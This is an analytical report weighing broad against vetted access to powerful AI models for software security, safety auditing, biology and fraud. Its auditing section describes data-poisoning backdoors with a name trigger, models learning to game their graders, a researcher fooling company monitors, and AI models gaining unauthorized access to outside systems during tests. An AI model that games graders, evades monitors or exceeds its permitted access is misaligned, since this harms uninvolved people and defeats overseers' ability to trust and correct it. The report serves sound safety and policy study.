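The withdrawal provides little evidence of what defenders lose without a strong model. R Street describes the lockout but names no organization that missed an attack or delayed a repair because of it. Mosk's data show no obvious dip either, since the Glasswing firms' largest increases in published flaws came from June onward. But companies publish flaws weeks after finding them, so monthly totals would blur an interruption this short.

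Even a real loss would have been hard to detect. If a company finds a flaw 19 days late, the delay does harm only if an attacker finds and uses the same flaw in the meantime. If the yearly rediscovery rates from the two 2017 studies are spread evenly over the year, other people would find between 3 and 10 of every 1,000 flaws in 19 days. The rate has probably risen since then, but attackers exploit only a small share of flaws. A pause in new reports may not have delayed any repairs where maintainers already had a long queue.

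Defenders also had a substitute in GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI upgraded the model for its vetted users on June 22. The new version scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws. According to R Street, Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent. The scores come from different companies and don't cover the models that Anthropic withdrew, but they suggest that a defender with access to both companies' programs lost little from the withdrawal.

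The episode couldn't settle the choice between vetted and broad access, because the public and restricted models became unavailable at the same time. Fable 5 already blocked most of the security work that Mythos 5 allowed, so the public lost less. The episode did show that defenders who depend on one closed model can lose it overnight through a government decision, while anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps it.

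### Which benefits need breadth

Vetting works best when the defenders can be identified in advance. The makers of Windows, Firefox and the Linux kernel are well known, and their fixes reach people who have never heard of Mythos. The few specialists who test power grids are also easy to identify. These defenders can be given the strongest tools without releasing them to the public.

| Source of protection | Who needs access | What vetting is likely to miss |
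|---|---|---|
| Repairs to widely used software | Its makers and maintainers | Makers in excluded countries, volunteers who never apply |
| Tests that attack a network to find its weak points | Specialist teams | Little, if approvals keep up with demand |
| Repairs to an organization's own code | Its owner or a supplier | Owners who can't pay for a supplier |
| Help during a break-in | Any victim, at short notice | Victims who haven't applied and have no supplier |
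| Flaws that strangers find and report | People nobody can identify beforehand | Newcomers, casual users and people who won't show identification |

The benefit in the last row is the hardest for a vetted program to replace. Individuals without Mythos contributed substantially to the increase Mosk measured, and a program that screened for a track record might have turned away the newcomers who reported flaws. A lighter check would admit more of them, but also more people who only pretend to be defenders.

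Much of the security work that unvetted people do doesn't require the most dangerous capabilities. A student who notices a missing permission check can report it without writing a working exploit, and public models can help with reading code. Broad access to a model that finds flaws and suggests repairs, with vetted access to one that also builds exploits, could therefore keep many of these people's contributions. But a model that can find a flaw in someone else's program also gives an attacker a place to start.

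## How much do safety researchers and outside auditors gain from access?

A maintainer who uses a model to search a software library for flaws needs only its answers, but safety researchers and outside auditors study the model itself. They want to know what it learned unintentionally in training, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and whether the developer's safeguards work. To find out, they often need to look inside the model or the company, which they may not be able to do even when anyone can use the model.

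### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access by how much of a system an auditor can examine. Black-box access lets auditors send questions and read the answers, and most outside audits of leading models at the time relied on it. White-box access adds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer) and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output. It also lets auditors fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. Some later studies also used training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

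| What outsiders get | What they can do with it | Where they usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Run standard tests, look for inputs that produce harmful answers | Any public service |
| Fine-tuning | Bring out hidden abilities, see how new training changes behavior | Open weights, some companies' services |
| Internal activations | Trace how the model arrives at an answer | Open weights, or the developer's permission |
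| Full weights | All of the above, plus stronger automated attacks and private copies | Open weights |
| Training checkpoints | Find out when a trait appeared | Usually the developer's permission |
| Internal documents | Check claims about training, monitoring and past incidents | The developer's permission |

Casper and colleagues object to audits that rely on asking a model questions and reading its answers, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a request fails, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. A developer who knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

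*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. Black-box testing works on any kind of model, auditors can repeat it easily, and the results describe the actual system. But the paper assumes that a system behaves in practice as it does in a test, and that assumption is less safe for newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, recognized one experiment as a test and chose its answer accordingly.

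Auditors don't always need their own copy of a model's weights to study its internals. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's computers but can't copy the weights. This would give auditors most of what open weights offer without also giving the weights to criminals. However, the developer would decide who gets access.

### Findings from models anyone can download

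In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed how harmless-looking training data can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German.

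The researchers then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Clarke and colleagues say the data in the first experiment didn't link German to the name in particular because every example contained both the task and the name. The ordinary lists showed the same task without German, so the name was what distinguished the German examples.

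Clarke and colleagues found a similar effect with harmful behavior. They trained the model on examples of an assistant gaming the test that graded its work, each with an instruction to do so. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers (ones reflecting aims its developers would not want) 6.7 percent of the time under that instruction, about as often as before training. When normal examples made up four-fifths of the data, the rate was 15.7 percent. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate did not change.

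An auditor could easily miss such a backdoor. Questions that never mention Michael don't reveal it, and neither reading the 5,000 lists nor training a test model on them alone helps. The auditor would need the whole mixture and permission to train on it.

Whether the effect carries over to the strongest models is unknown. It appeared in a second small model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, where the share of German answers to Michael rose from 0 to 98.7 percent. But when the researchers trained Gemma on 100,000 of the poisoned lists and no ordinary ones, it still learned to answer in German, reaching 74 percent in one run. The amount of clean data needed evidently depends on the model and the size of the dataset, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a model hundreds of times larger would behave.

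Tests on small models can also understate a problem. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models to give obsolete names for birds. OpenAI's closed model GPT-4.1 began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century, but open-weight models did so much less. A researcher who had tested only open-weight models might have dismissed the effect as minor. In the new study, adding modern bird names raised the share of such answers in Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 71.9 percent, again only for Michael.

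These experiments depended more on being able to fine-tune the models than on being able to download them. The GPT-4.1 result shows that outsiders can do some of this work on a closed model if the company lets them train it. Open weights also let researchers run dozens of variations without asking permission, and let others repeat the work on exactly the same model years later. Some of Clarke's colleagues work at Anthropic, yet they experimented on other companies' open-weight models.

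### Watching a trait develop during training

Some safety questions concern how a model came to be the way it is, and researchers can't answer them by studying the finished weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines one such question, in work done at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. A model may learn to do what the grader rewards instead of what its developers want. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

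Researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Any difference in the copies' behavior must have come from the documents about the grader.

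Højmark and colleagues did this with checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what the grader would supposedly reward. This tendency also grew during training across 14 coding tests, by amounts that varied from test to test. The run included no safety training, so the figures reflect an effect of reinforcement learning, not the behavior of the version of o3 that customers used.

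Publishing o3 would have allowed this comparison only if OpenAI had released the checkpoints as well as the final weights. Companies rarely release checkpoints of their leading models.

The same paper includes an experiment that outsiders could repeat on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The documents shifted the ordinary version's behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for versions that had learned to cheat on tests. This supports the method, because it picked out models with a known tendency to game their graders. The closed checkpoints provided evidence that a similar tendency can develop in a leading company's own training, even when nobody intends to teach it.

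Other companies' models show signs of it too. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. Outsiders know about this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

### What auditors learn inside a company

An auditor has to judge the company as well as the model, including whether staff would notice if an AI agent did something dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal version of its risk report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do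 more harm. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wider access to Claude would not have revealed this, because that monitoring covers how models behave inside the company.

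Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the monitoring directly. According to METR (2026), the researcher played the role of a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had not been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

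METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and the raw text of the models' reasoning. Public services often show users only a summary of that text, or none of it.

Preparing for an outside audit can uncover problems that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

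The terms of access also affect what an audit is worth. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it made no redactions and their conclusions stayed the same. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a stronger arrangement that gives a METR team roughly the same access as employees. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

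METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outside experts can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

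Reviewers with this kind of access do disagree with the company that grants it:

- In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR received extra nonpublic material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research.
- For the August report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

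These benefits come from vetted access and would exist even if the public couldn't use Claude. But six researchers can't investigate every question that thousands of outsiders might think of, and a company that disliked its auditors could decline to renew the arrangement.

### Testers nobody invited

Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but useful tests often break the company's rules. A tester has to ask for dangerous instructions to find out whether a model gives them, and the company may treat the request as misuse and close the account.

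In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of suspension or a lawsuit was discouraging independent research. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. They thought companies' existing programs for selected researchers were no substitute, partly because the company being tested chose who could join.

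Testers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs modeled on those for software, and a way to send each report to every affected company. Sharing reports matters because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on other models. Software has CVE numbers to help companies track shared flaws, but Longpre and colleagues considered the equivalent for AI seriously underdeveloped.

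These proposals do not bind any company, so a tester's protection still depends largely on what each company promises. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt this kind of research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that most of the obstacles came from companies' control over their own services, which an exemption would not change. A student who happens to find a serious problem may have only the terms of service to rely on, without an agreement like the one that sets out the rights of METR's team.

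Open weights remove much of this difficulty. When testers run a model on their own computers, the developer can't suspend their accounts, block their questions or change the model halfway through a study. This is probably the clearest safety benefit that downloadable models have over vetted access, since it extends to people no company would have thought to invite. But the benefit is limited to the downloaded model, and someone would still have to test a closed model to find out whether it has the same problem.

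### Harm from the same access

Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for dangerous abilities that a model doesn't normally show, but it also lets anyone else bring out those abilities and use them. With open weights, the developer can't tell which is happening. Published findings can also be misused. Clarke and colleagues warn developers that checking training data piece by piece can miss a backdoor, but an attacker can learn from the same experiments how to hide one.

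Vetted testing can hurt strangers as well. In an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, the UK's AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model ran without its usual security safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the model going beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations that had never agreed to take part. The evaluation exposed behavior that developers needed to know about, but AISI no longer leaves the internet connected as standard in such tests.

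The academic literature also contains more work on breaking AI systems than on protecting them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted 644 papers about attacks and 518 about defenses among those cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences, the ratio was 2.1 to 1. It averaged 2.15 to 1 across 15 other surveys for which Zhang could calculate it.

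The figure of 1.24 depends heavily on which reviews are in the sample. One review, about attacks that use only questions and answers, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers. Another, about defenses with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. Before Zhang removed papers that appeared in more than one review, the overall ratio of attack to defense papers was 1.40. Leaving out only the first review lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.92. Attack papers outnumber defense papers in each case, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

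Zhang attributes the scarcity of published defenses to the way researchers judge each other's work. An attack paper succeeds if it breaks one system once, often under favorable conditions, while a defense has to withstand many attacks, including new ones designed to beat it, without making the system much slower or less useful. Companies may also keep their best defenses private, in which case published papers make defenses look scarcer than they are.

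More attack papers don't necessarily mean more harm. Zhang doesn't want less attack research and calls it essential, because developers can't protect a system until they know how it fails. The worry is that researchers keep finding new weaknesses in areas where the main threats are already well known but working protections are scarce. Open-source maintainers face a similar imbalance, with more flaws reported than repaired.

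No study found so far estimates the net value of wider access for safety research and auditing. No public catalog links AI safety findings to the changes developers made in response, as catalogs do for software flaws. If Clarke and colleagues' results led a company to change how it checks its training data, and this prevented a backdoor, outsiders might never learn of it. They also couldn't easily tell if an attacker had used the same paper to plant one.

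## Does the argument hold for biology and fraud?

A fix to curl can protect billions of devices because copying it costs almost nothing. But AI can help someone work with a dangerous virus or imitate a relative's voice on the phone, and defenses against those harms are harder to copy. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when publishing AI research makes people safer even though criminals could misuse it. They warned against assuming that the answer for software applies to other fields.

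Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full model because of concerns about mass-produced fake news and product reviews. It called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure," a term from computer security. People who wanted such models published at once also used arguments from computer security. Grover's developers, who had built that model to write fake news, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments often made sense for software flaws, but that nobody had shown they applied to AI.

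### Three tests for dangerous knowledge

Most of their framework comes down to three questions:

- Would attackers have the knowledge anyway?
- Can attackers and defenders put it to use?
- Does a good defense exist, and can it reach everyone who needs it?

Attackers who can discover something for themselves, or learn it from each other, gain little from its publication. The same is true of defenders, and large technology companies could often work out a new AI method without help. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse for publishing that another group would soon publish the same result. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Many small risks can add up, for example over a series of model releases.

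Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A scientific paper mainly helps experts, while a finished tool also helps people with little training. A chatbot that answers a beginner's questions probably reaches even more people, so access to a model can be riskier than access to the research behind it.

Software does well on the question about defenses. Shevlane and Dafoe write that programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates deliver it to users. This now looks too optimistic, since many AI-written repairs stopped one exploit but let another through, and thousands of reported flaws had no known patch in November 2026. Still, a good patch costs almost nothing to copy. Mechanical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to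 work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building.

Some knowledge offers defenders almost nothing. For example, a design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws, because AI can imitate people and exploit ordinary social habits. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They argue from general features of each field, without measurements, and leave out the scientific and economic benefits of open research.

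### Why biological defenses spread slowly

Attackers can already read published biology, so a model helps them only if it makes that knowledge easier to use. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

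Defense is much harder in biology than in software. There is still no vaccine against HIV, for example. Even when a vaccine is possible, people have to develop, test and manufacture it, then give it to one person at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year from the publication of the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and health workers then had to give billions of doses. Defenders in biology therefore have trouble covering every point, and being able to do so is one of the four conditions under which more effort on both sides eventually favors the defender.

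Bengio and colleagues also list defenses that don't depend on identifying the pathogen in advance, such as reducing the spread of disease indoors and developing drugs that work against many viruses. These could protect people from natural outbreaks too, but somebody has to pay for them before an attack.

AI may speed up research on vaccines and drugs, which would protect people who never used a model. But most of the people who do this research work at universities, companies and health agencies that a developer can identify in advance. Software also benefits from strangers who find and report flaws in programs such as curl, and they have no obvious counterpart in biology. Limiting access to vetted users would therefore probably preserve more of the protective benefit in biology than in software, although no study has measured this yet.

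Limits on chatbots would not affect the many specialized AI tools for biology that are already public. In one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23 percent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards.

### A trial with 153 beginners

A high score on a written test does not show that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether models can give that help. In an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

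The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Few participants completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

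Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they added afterward. They estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight handicap) to 2.62 times.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also often made mistakes in one task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. During the trial, people with AI became less convinced that it was useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

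The trial does not show that AI is harmless in biology. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026, and experts might have used them better than beginners did. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would be harder.

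The trial also measured only how much AI might help an attacker. None of the participants were developing vaccines or ways to detect outbreaks, so even a precise result would not show how much harm AI could prevent.

### Repairing the screening of DNA orders

Some biological defenses are computer programs, and these can spread as easily as other software. Companies that make DNA to order use screening programs to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether these programs could recognize dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned.

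According to heise online's *Study*, researchers used open-source AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and gave them to four commercial screening systems. Thousands got through. The variants were only computer designs, so it is unclear how many would have worked as real proteins.

*The Paraphrase Project* then helped four DNA companies improve their screening. GlobalSpec reports that the updated programs caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences. The researchers shared the sensitive details through controlled access, so specialists can check the work without the details being made public.

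This is a favorable case by Shevlane and Dafoe's tests because a defense existed, a few companies could install it, and the people it protected did not have to do anything. But it is weaker evidence for broad access. Open-source tools helped the researchers find the problem, but an attacker could have used the same tools to exploit it. The paper's 12 authors were also specialists whom a vetting program would probably have admitted.

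Even after the repair, three percent of the most dangerous sequences still got through, and better screening software doesn't help at a company that doesn't screen its orders. The programs look for proteins already known to be dangerous. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting new ones a significant challenge for the future.

### Why people can't be patched against fraud

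Many frauds work by persuading a person to hand over money, so repairing a computer may not stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit they can't easily give up. Many tools for making fake content are also cheap or free and require no technical expertise, according to Bengio and colleagues.

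Controlled tests suggest that people are bad at spotting fakes. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. In another, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people identified correctly from 10.7 to 21.6 percent, which left almost four in five undetected. A label also helps only if someone has already identified the video as suspicious, and a criminal is unlikely to add one.

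An automatic detector might do better than a person, but criminals can test their fakes against it and use only the ones it misses. Grover's developers found that fake articles their detector had missed were harder to detect unless they trained it on many such articles. A detector for phone calls would also have to listen to private conversations, and most of its warnings could be wrong.

Suppose a phone company carries a million calls, 100 of which use a cloned voice. A detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine calls would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones, so customers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

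Broad access also seems to protect fewer people besides the user from fraud than from software flaws. Someone who asks a chatbot about a suspicious message may save their own money, but the scammer can send the same message to someone else. Other people benefit if the recipient reports the message to a bank, phone company or website that can block the scammer for all its customers.

### What the loss figures show

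People in the United States reported losing $20.9 billion to online crime in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fraud accounted for about 85 percent of the losses. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 contained information related to AI, and these involved losses of $893 million, about 4 percent of the total.

The real share could be much higher, because many victims do not realize that a scammer used AI. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams, including $632 million in complaints that mentioned AI. The average loss in those complaints was about $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment scams. AI may make the scams more effective, but people who lose more may also describe the scam in more detail and so be more likely to mention AI. Even when a scammer used AI, the victim might have lost the money without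 it. The FBI did not record AI use in 2023 or 2024, so its figures can't show a trend.

Losses to impersonation scams, which voice cloning should make easier, rose in the United States but fell in Britain. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reports that losses to scammers posing as businesses rose from $866 million in 2024 to nearly $1 billion in 2025. Losses to those posing as government officials rose from $789 million to about $920 million. UK Finance (2026), the British banking trade body, reports that losses to impersonation fraud fell by 12 percent and that losses to CEO fraud, in which criminals pose as a company's chief executive, were the lowest on record.

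The two countries define these crimes differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But criminals in both could use much the same AI tools, which suggests that other factors matter a great deal. UK Finance credits investment in prevention and customer education. British banks must also refund many victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments. Although no software update can stop people from believing scammers, a bank can add a check to every customer's payments at once.

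British criminals seem to have changed their methods in response. Losses from payments that victims did not authorize, such as purchases with stolen card details, fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million, and banks stopped 70 pence of every pound that criminals tried to steal this way. But losses from payments that victims were tricked into making themselves rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million, and investment fraud rose by 40 percent. Total losses therefore grew by 4 percent, even though defenses against some kinds of fraud had improved.

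Two-thirds of the cases in which victims made the payment themselves began online, often on websites whose owners bear little of the loss and so have less reason than banks to prevent fraud. In one field test, UK Finance and a major platform used shared intelligence to screen advertisements, and detection of fraudulent ones rose by 30 percent. UK Finance does not give the original detection rate or say how much money the test saved. It is also campaigning for technology companies to pay more toward fraud prevention.

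These loss figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes. Banks use AI to spot unusual payments, and criminals use it to write more convincing messages, so the totals reflect both uses.

| Field | Can the defense be copied? | How fast does it arrive? | Who must adopt it? | Evidence on the net sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, at almost no cost | Hours to months after a patch is ready, but some devices never get it | Maintainers, suppliers and users | Tests of attack and repair, Mosk's study of vetted access, records of attacks |
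| Biology | Screening software can, but a vaccine has to be made and given dose by dose | Quickly for software updates, usually years for a new vaccine | DNA companies, vaccine makers, health services and the public | An inconclusive trial of help to beginners and one repaired defense, with no measure of the balance |
| Fraud | Payment checks can, but people's caution can't | Quickly for a bank's own checks, slowly for people's habits | Banks, websites, phone companies and potential victims | Loss totals and tests of detection, none of which isolates the effect of AI |
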